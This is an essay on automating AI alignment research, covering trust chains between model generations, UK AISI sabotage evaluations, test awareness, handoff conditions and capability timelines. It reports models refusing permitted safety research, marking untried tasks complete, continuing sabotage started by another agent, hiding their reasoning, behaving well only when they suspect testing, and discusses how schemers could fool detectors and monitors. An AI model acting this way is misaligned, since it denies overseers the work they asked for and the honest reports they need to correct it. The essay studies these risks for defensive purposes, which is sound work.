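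Using AI agents to study similar models can go wrong in three ways. The agents may have the same blind spots as the model they study. Each generation of models may be judged trustworthy by the one before, so that an early mistake affects every later verdict. And a scheming agent has a motive to do the work badly. A second opinion from another copy of the same model is easy to get and will catch some careless slips, but it won't catch a blind spot that both copies have. If both copies are scheming, it will only make the team more confident.

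### Shared blind spots

In the ten-failures experiment, Claude models did the research, monitored the code, ran the audits and judged the results. Suppose Claude models tend to miss a particular kind of flattery. Even if all of them are honest, the research agent won't try to train it away, the auditor won't try to elicit it, and the judge won't mark it down.

Chen and colleagues used benchmarks built by other researchers, and the models with the failures came from other companies. But when Sonnet 5 later post-trained an early version of Opus 4.8, the model being repaired was also a Claude.

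AI agents can share errors with one another in any field of research, but in AI safety the model they study may share those errors too. If an AI reviewer and the model it reviews have learned the same fault from similar training, the reviewer is most likely to miss that fault. Its record of finding faults in other companies' models may therefore overstate how well it finds them in models whose training resembles its own.

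### Each generation vouches for the next

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. People might check the first model thoroughly by themselves. That model would then do most of the checking of its successor, which would do the same for its own successor.

If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right when the earlier ones were right, the chance that five in a row are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

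| Chance that each verdict is right | Three in a row | Five in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

This calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. It counts every wrong verdict as a failure, but a team that wrongly rejects a sound model loses only time. If half of the wrong verdicts were of this kind, the chance of getting through five generations without approving an unsound model would be 88%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Suppose that whenever an unsound model is approved, there is a 50% chance that the problem is found and fixed in the next round of work. The chance that the fifth model is sound is then 91%, and it stays at about that level however long the chain gets.

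In other respects, 0.77 is too optimistic. Later models will be more capable and probably harder to judge. If the accuracy of the verdicts fell by five percentage points with each model, from 95% to 75%, the chance that all five were right would be only 44%. The 50% chance of repair may also be too high, because a misaligned model that passes then helps judge the next one. And nobody knows whether the initial accuracy is 95%, since there are no known correct answers to check the verdicts against.

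Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, hopes that if the first AI systems people rely on are aligned and wise enough, they will make their successors more aligned and wiser than themselves. Greenblatt calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, just as a ball that starts anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom. The chance of a right verdict would rise with each generation in the chain.

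Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to get into. If the AI systems get a good start, Greenblatt puts the chance that they would go on to manage the risks successfully at perhaps more than 90%. But the essay mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming. It is also hard to train a model to make later handoffs go well, because people can't check the results effectively.

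Greenblatt would defer first to systems only a little above the minimum ability needed, because they are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. People could also defer on some tasks and keep others. This division seems right for a team of twenty. It also shortens the chain, because the decisions the team keeps don't depend on an earlier model's assessment.

### When the worker may want to fail

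Carlsmith explains why possible scheming raises the standard for AI research by comparing it to a manager's review of an employee's work. The manager usually looks for honest mistakes, or for work polished to get a good performance review, but needs stricter checks if the employee may be trying to make the company fail. A saboteur can plan to stay undetected long after the review. Science has a good record of judging research, but reviewers in physics and biology have seldom had to deal with many colleagues who wanted the field to go wrong.

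A scheming agent can also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse work than it is able to do. Strict review doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who rejects a bad experiment still can't see the better one the agent withheld.

Carlsmith still sees three ways to automate alignment research safely. The simplest is that the first AI systems good enough for the job turn out not to be schemers. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and the first systems able to match top human researchers might be built in much the same way. They might also not need the long-term goals that scheming requires, since an agent can run an experiment on honesty without caring what the world looks like in ten years.

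If such systems would scheme by default, people might still detect and prevent it, partly with the help of weaker AI. If that failed, people could try to get useful research out of systems that are scheming. Carlsmith says this idea should scare us and that we should first look for another plan. Using scheming systems this way would require checks that catch any sabotage, some way to stop sandbagging, and no opportunity for the systems to do catastrophic harm by other means. Carlsmith would use them only until they had produced the research needed to rule out scheming in later systems.

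A small team should probably combine these options. It can't trust the character of a possible schemer, so it has to judge the work entirely by the result. That is feasible for a training method that people can test on new data, but much harder for an argument that the new model is safe. Containment and monitoring can limit the harm a scheming agent does, but they don't show whether the agent's findings are true.

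### Testing whether models sabotage safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested for this kind of sabotage directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and got tasks, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor, all of which it could do badly without saying so. Some tasks were meant to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, while others had ordinary aims such as improving its mathematics. In some scenarios the work would change the assistant itself.

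The researchers confirmed no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few transcripts. People read a subset of these and found only false alarms. In most of them, the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Sometimes they objected to the aim, arguing, for example, that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. Sometimes they said that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training, or that a change to a production model needed human approval. The refusal rate depended heavily on the purpose of the research but, overall, not on whether the work would change the assistant itself. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar refusals.

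Models also refused work outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the case study because the text described deception scenarios. A researcher on another project wanted help altering transcripts so that models in a test would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

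An open refusal is far better for a team than quiet sabotage, because the team knows about it and can do the work another way. But these refusals were most common in research on autonomy and self-preservation, where a safety team most needs help. When the models worked without a user, they also often marked tasks as complete without attempting them, so a team counting finished tasks would have included them.

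UK AISI's next round of tests, reported in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covered Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios. The tests again found no spontaneous sabotage, and refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. A second test started each model partway through a task in which an earlier agent had already begun to sabotage the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, the model's own reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

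The 7% is how often Mythos Preview continued sabotage that someone else had started, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would sabotage research on its own. The figure matters to a team whose agents take over one another's unfinished work, as they do in large projects, because one bad agent could then have more influence than its own output suggests.

These results offer limited reassurance about the models tested. Finding no cases in 297 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and at that rate a team whose agents submit 2,000 findings a week could get 20 sabotaged ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of getting away with it. The evidence also comes partly from one of the models tested, because Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users and computer systems in the case study, including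 in its own tests.

### Models that suspect a test

A test of honesty is weak evidence if the model knows it is a test. In the case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. The two sources used different tests, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A team also can't assume that monitors will catch what the tests miss. Based on pre-release testing, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible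 to monitor are weakening.

A hypothetical example shows how much evidence a team loses when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that an honest model passes each test 99% of the time. If a schemer never suspected a test and passed half the time, ten passes in a row would lower the team's estimate to about 0.01%. Now suppose the schemer suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 98% of tests, and ten passes lower the estimate only to 9%. The team sees the same results in both cases, and making ten of the tests realistic enough to avoid suspicion would help much more than adding another hundred of the same kind.

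Most models that wonder whether they are being tested aren't scheming, and a model can suspect a test without acting differently, but there is some evidence that this suspicion can change behaviour. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated more with misuse and was slightly more deceptive. The effect was small but consistent. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects test awareness to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at concealing it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that some models already reason about how to respond strategically to a test.

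More realistic simulations make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested, but only up to a point. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and usual behavior of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so closely that models could hardly tell a simulation from real use on ordinary tasks. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as simulations, mainly because the stakes were so high.

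The institute replies that if a real task would arouse the same suspicion, the test still represents real use. An agent on a safety team, with a job like making models accept shutdown, might wonder every day whether its work was a test, and behave well for that reason. One might object to relying on that suspicion as the main protection, since an agent could learn from months of routine work that nobody was testing it.

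### Conditions for letting AI take over

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher who wants to replace human safety researchers with AI, asks when doing so would be safer than keeping people in charge. According to Clymer, the AI agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and also more trustworthy, meaning roughly that they are as safe as they have appeared to be.

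Clymer expects the first condition to be fairly easy to test. For example, a company could remove a year of safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. Trust is harder to establish. Clymer's main argument is that an agent which behaves safely in tests will probably behave safely in similar real work, unless it is faking. It would be odd for its behavior to suddenly get worse if nothing in the system was aiming at that. So a team that could rule out faking, and whose tests resembled the real work, would have good grounds to trust the agent.

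No test resembles years of independent research. Clymer's answer is to extend the tasks gradually and have the agents check one another. This requires the agents' failures to be no more similar to each other than to a person's. A hundred copies of the company's best model clearly don't meet this requirement, because one persuasive philosophical argument could change the values of every copy, whereas a human overseer might notice it spreading.

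Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about alignment, objected that training can't produce better judgement than the judges have. If a panel always gives the prize to the most reassuring essay about AI risk, an AI system trained on its choices will learn to reassure. Clymer replied with a concrete proposal to train a model to imitate a top researcher doing three months of work, have several copies of it build and check an imitation of six months of work, and keep doubling the duration. Because each step is small, the main danger is that the new imitation is faking.

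Another commenter thought all such plans fail at this point. The team will probably see signs of scheming early on, and if it trains the model until the signs disappear, it may only have taught the model to hide them. Someone else suggested keeping the scheming detector out of training. When it finds scheming, the team discards the model and trains a new one by a different method. Clymer added that a team could train against one detector and use another to check whether the training had removed the scheming or just the signs. Neither idea guarantees success, since a team that tries enough methods may eventually produce a model that fools its detector by luck. But that should take far longer than it would if the team trained against the detector, and a small team can adopt the rule at no cost.

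Clymer partly backed away from the imitation proposal, which was meant to illustrate how trust could carry over from step to step. In practice, Clymer expects companies to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers. That leaves Yudkowsky's question open for the parts of alignment research that nobody can check.

### The comparison with hiring

Rohin Shah compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. A manager with a lot of work to do wants the most competent people available, including people more competent than the manager. Some new hires may be disruptive, and some may do work that looks good only because the manager can't judge it. Shah thinks these risks are more severe with AI but don't require a different way of thinking. He also considers it misleading to describe a safety plan that uses AI as just getting AI to do the work, as it would be to describe a manager's whole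 plan as hiring people and letting them do the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo extended the comparison by imagining a nonprofit that hires a person who comes as ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as anyone else. Some of the copies join the department that hires and trains staff, where they help write the employee manual and the tests for new applicants, who are their younger siblings. Each new sibling gets the highest loyalty score so far, which reassures the founders. But if the early copies in that department were a bad choice, they will choose more like themselves, and the founders may eventually lose control of the organisation. Kokotajlo added that the current copies already cheat on assignments and mislead their managers more often than human staff do.

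Shah replied that Kokotajlo was overestimating human employees, who prepare for interviews, flatter their superiors and mislead their managers, and are mostly better than AI systems at not getting caught. He added that organisations have imperfect ways of dealing with this, and that people can inspect and alter AI systems in ways they can't with staff. If these were the only problems with automated alignment research, Shah would be optimistic enough to work on something else. Kokotajlo answered that human organisations do drift away from their purpose as they grow, and that the speed of the AI copies would make the drift much worse.

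Shah and Kokotajlo disagree less about scheming than this suggests. Shah agreed that the evidence so far shouldn't reassure anyone much, because the models aren't yet capable enough for their good behaviour to show very much. They differ mainly on whether ordinary management can keep up with the faults already visible. Shah's view is more convincing for a department of a large company, which has many managers and time to correct a bad appointment. A team of ten to thirty people that supervises thousands of fast AI workers, and lets those workers help choose their own successors, is closer to the founders in Kokotajlo's story.

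### Evidence from outside the circle

A team can reduce the circularity by asking, for each important finding, what would have revealed a mistake shared by every copy of the research model. Several kinds of evidence can reveal such mistakes, though none is completely independent.

Computer programs with no training or motives, such as proof checkers, come closest to providing an independent check on AI research agents. A short program that recalculates a reported score from the raw data can also do this, as long as the agents neither wrote the program nor supplied altered data. A small team should run such programs on every numerical result, since they cost almost nothing to run. They can confirm a model's score on a test of deception, but not whether the test measures deception.

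Models from other developers can review more than numerical results. They have different weights and post-training, and a scheming model has no obvious reason to hide sabotage by a rival company's model. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors barely beat chance at telling sabotaged from honest safety research. The best AI auditors did somewhat better, and people and different models caught different flaws, which is a good argument for using a mix of human and AI reviewers. However, developers train on much of the same public text, so a mistaken idea common in alignment research will probably turn up in all their models.

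A company may also refuse to send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor. The team can avoid this problem by running another developer's open-weight model on the company's own machines. Of all the outside sources, this probably adds the most for the staff time it takes. One person could set up the model as a second reviewer for all important findings, and the team would then read mainly the cases where the two reviewers disagree.

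An older model from the same company is easier to get but less independent. If the team has kept a copy, the new model can't have tampered with it, and Greenblatt's argument that weaker systems are less likely to scheme gives some reason to prefer the older model as a judge of motives. But the two models may share training data and habits. The older model may also be too weak to follow the new one's best work, and the gap will grow with each generation. The team could use it for simple, specific questions, such as whether an agent left out a failed run, but shouldn't give much weight to its approval of a difficult argument.

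Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, gives evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. It is especially useful when a model may suspect that it is being tested. With access to the weights, the team can suppress the internal signs of that suspicion, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the ordinary test results were too favourable. If it doesn't, the team should be only slightly reassured, because it may have suppressed the wrong thing. If the research model built the tools and explained the findings, the team would again be trusting the kind of system it is trying to check. Two or three people who understand one detector well, and make sure that nobody trains against it, would be more useful than a large collection of detectors that the team needs agents to interpret.

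Human replication takes the most staff time. A person repeats the study from the question onwards, with new code and new test cases, and without reading the agents' version first. If this takes 40 hours, a team with 400 hours of review time a week could replicate ten findings if it did no other review. The team could therefore replicate only a tiny share of the agents' output. Choosing that share at random would be a poor defence against a schemer, which could do honest work almost everywhere and spoil only the few results that matter.

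The team should replicate the dozen or so claims on which its verdict about a new model depends. That would take 480 hours per verdict, or a little over a week of the whole team's review time. The people doing it couldn't use the research model as their coding assistant, which by now may be the hardest part, and they would still share the field's mistaken assumptions. But they would have evidence for the main claims that didn't come from the models whose reliability was in question.

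## Whether the work can be done in time

The fifth premise is that the research happens soon enough to affect the systems that pose the danger. A team can easily spare a week for replication when the next model is a year away, but not when it is a month away. The useful period begins when agents begin to speed up alignment research substantially, and ends when newer systems become too dangerous to study or development moves too fast for people to follow.

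The length of the window depends mostly on how fast the company improves its models, and competition gives the leadership a reason not to slow down. It also depends on containment, since a team that can safely contain a scheming model can study it for longer. A team of ten to thirty people might open the window a little earlier by getting better alignment work out of the agents they already have. They have almost no influence over when it closes, because other people decide when to train the next model and what to use it for.

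### Four phases

Greenblatt and a co-author planned for this period in an alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. They call it a very rough draft. It has four phases:

1. **Preparation** has already begun. Models are too weak to pose a major threat to humanity and don't yet transform safety research. The phase ends when AI speeds up the labour in AI research more than threefold, or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job.
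2. **Mitigation** begins at that point. Models are now very useful for safety work, but also capable enough that scheming is a serious concern.
3. **The pause** begins when models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The company stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
4. **Handoff** comes when AI systems take over virtually all the work of building their successors, along with the strategic decisions.

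The threefold speed-up applies to labour, and overall progress speeds up by less. An earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* was that engineers working 1.6 times as fast sped up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

Greenblatt and a co-author expect AI labour to speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety results are harder to check. In one estimate, they calculate the safety speed-up by raising the speed-up in AI research labour to the power of 0.6. A threefold speed-up in AI research labour then gives a 1.9-fold speed-up in safety, and a fifteenfold one gives about fivefold. They estimate that the safety speed-up averages about threefold over the period between those two points.

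### Forty person-years in six months

Suppose 20 people have six months, and agents let them work at four times their normal speed. They would do 40 person-years of work instead of 10. The fourfold speed-up is a generous assumption, since it requires agents to take over more than three-quarters of the work.

Suppose the capabilities researchers have agents too, and the company now progresses four times as fast. A window that would have lasted two years at the old pace then lasts six months. The team of 20, also working four times as fast, does the equivalent of 40 person-years of work before the window closes. It would have done the same amount in two years without agents.

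In general, if N people have a window that would last D years at the old pace, and agents speed up alignment research a times and capabilities progress c times, the team can do

N × D × a / c

person-years of work. The next table uses 20 people and two years.

| Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Length of window | Person-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 months | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 months | 160 |
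| 4 | 4 | 6 months | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 months | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 months | 80 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 months | 40 |

The team's speed relative to the company's matters more than either speed alone. A team that doubles its speed gains nothing if the company does the same, and may even lose, because some steps take as long as before. For example, if the post-training staff accept one change a quarter, shortening the window from six months to three leaves the team one chance to improve a model instead of two.

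Nobody knows how many person-years alignment requires. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks the problem is probably solvable, but not in three months, and probably not in time. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, and the roadmap both focus mostly on systems far more capable than people. With forty person-years of work, a team might make a lot of progress on fixing known faults in the next model and still not solve the problem of aligning those more capable systems.

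### Without a responsible leader

The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and will make large sacrifices to lower the risk. Even so, Greenblatt and a co-author write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

In Plan D, the company doesn't pause. Greenblatt and the co-author expect that companies will tend to push capabilities too far too quickly, then hand over control without deciding to, as people become too slow to keep track of what the AI systems are doing. The safety team would then go from mitigation to handoff with no gap between them.

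The missing pause would have come when the team was most productive. Suppose the team's speed-up rises steadily from twofold to tenfold over the six months. The 20 people would do the equivalent of 60 person-years of unassisted work, nearly half of it in the last two months. An extra month would add about 3 person-years at the beginning and about 17 at the end. This is the main reason for pausing late, as long as the company can still contain its models.

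This also explains the roadmap's remark that under Plan D, if the company keeps training more capable models and the safety team can't stop it, the team may have to wait for those models before it can finish even the basic research needed for a handoff. A responsible company could stop at the minimum level of capability needed and take its time, but a Plan D team would have fewer months to work and would rely on stronger agents to compensate.

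Stronger agents are more likely to scheme, and the team has less time to check them. More capable agents may not help if people are the limit, because the agents have to wait until somebody understands their last result. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research essay on deferring to AI systems, still considers a rushed handoff probably the best option for people who can't get more time, but warns that it carries huge risks. A Plan D team might not get to choose when the handoff happens.

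### Whether capabilities research automates sooner

Whether the ratio favours the team depends partly on whether agents learn to do alignment research or capabilities research first. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin argues that capabilities research has the advantage because its feedback is safer and more direct.

Griffin's example is a company that wants a model to make money. It could train the model on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, and finally on raising a company's valuation by any legal means. Each step measures the goal more directly and costs more if it goes wrong, but an irresponsible company could survive several failures and learn from them. Vague questions also get answered eventually. It may be hard to say whether a research idea is good, but researchers can later check whether it improves benchmark scores.

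Alignment research may have no equally direct test that is safe to run. Griffin concludes that automated alignment could fail for this reason even if the problem is solvable in principle.

One commenter replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. If that continues, the team can test its methods on a model only slightly weaker than the next one. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is an example. The reply works well for faults that every model shows to some degree, but less well for scheming, because a small increase in ability might be enough to let a model get away with it for the first time.

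The same commenter pointed out that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. But this doesn't help with timing, because capabilities researchers mostly do have a measurable goal.

The roadmap offers a more useful reply, which is that safety research probably gains more from extra labour, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities research does. If both groups get unlimited agents, the capabilities researchers may soon be waiting for processors to run large training experiments, while the safety researchers still have plenty of experiments that need little computing power. This could keep the ratio near 1 or even above it, even though agents are better at capabilities work. A small team with a small share of the processors would benefit less.

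Companies could also train agents on research that is hard to check, for example by asking them to rediscover results in mathematics or physics. Greenblatt and the co-author hope the reasoning skills would carry over to alignment. They also warn that this training is itself capabilities research, so it might shorten the time available for alignment work.

Griffin cautions that progress in alignment and progress in capabilities have no common unit, so moving at the same speed does not guarantee success. People must solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. Depending on how much of the problem remains, a team could fall behind in the ratio and still finish in time, or stay ahead and fail.

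### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best public evidence on capabilities progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

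Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. A window for safety work that would have lasted two years at the old pace would last about 13 months at 1.9 times that pace, 18 months at 1.3 and 8 months at 3.

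Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

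If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Since labour is only one input to progress, the speed-up in labour is probably larger. Anthropic may therefore be near or past the threefold mark at which the roadmap's second phase begins, but METR's estimate can't confirm this because it measures progress rather than labour.

A team may not notice when the window opens. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

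Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up shows that extra labour helps at least somewhat despite a shortage of computing power, but the shortage could still slow progress later, when labour is far more plentiful.

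Alignment research has no equivalent measurement, so a safety team can at least roughly estimate c but has to guess a. This makes it hard to tell whether the team is catching up or falling behind.

### What a concerned company did

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, he announced several measures at Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the largest one. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely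 more than a few months apart.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones.

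The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled both measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research, which includes most of the work that leads to more capable systems, continues during the delay.

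The 14-day wait causes a longer delay if the company continues to observe it, because it then applies every time a better model could start improving the next one. Lifland's median estimate is that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

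These forecasts come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and the medians summarise very wide distributions. But the contrast between six weeks and two or three days doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Twenty people working at four times their normal speed would do less than one person-year of work in three days.

The delay looks better to a team trying to fix the next model in particular. The team gets six more weeks before training begins, which at fourfold speed is worth about nine person-years. The 14-day wait might also improve the ratio itself. As Amodei describes the proposal, it restricts only work that makes future models more capable, so safety researchers could use the newest model while capabilities researchers were still waiting.

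Some readers questioned how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this.

A company that didn't take misalignment seriously would start the next training run as soon as the processors were free, and set each new model to work on its successor the same day. It wouldn't hold back new models from general release, which Anthropic has done according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It would have no reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic has begun to do according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The safety team would then have to measure the company's pace without their help, and might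 not have access to the data.

### What a team can prepare beforehand

A team can save time in the window by doing some jobs before it opens. The best candidates are jobs that agents won't speed up much. Suppose people need six weeks to decide which faults to work on and to agree with other departments on access to models, and the agents can't start until this is done. If the team does this inside the window, it gives up about nine person-years of work that it could have done at fourfold speed. If it does it beforehand, it gives up only 2.3 person-years. Starting early has no such advantage for a job that agents will soon do four times as fast.

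The team should build benchmarks first. Greenblatt and a co-author expect building good tests to be a large part of the plan's difficulty, and possibly most of it. The team could start with faults that have no public benchmark and build several tests for each, including at least one that the agents never see. It could also keep some of its own findings offline to test agents on later.

Most tools can wait, since next year's agents will write them better and faster. The exceptions are the scoring programs and log storage used to check the agents. A scheming model shouldn't write its own monitor, so the team should build these now, by hand or with models too weak to scheme competently.

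The task list should record how much review time and computing power each project needs, and how capable the agents must be. The team can then start projects that need a stronger model on the day it arrives. Some projects should be ready to start if training pauses unexpectedly, because even a company unconcerned about safety may stop training after a serious accident, and the processors might be free for only two weeks.

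The team also needs a plan for when it catches a model scheming. The plan should specify which logs and model copies to keep, and who outside the team will rerun the test. Managers who want to keep developing AI as fast as possible may suspect that the safety staff staged the incident, and the team will have little time to convince them that it was real.
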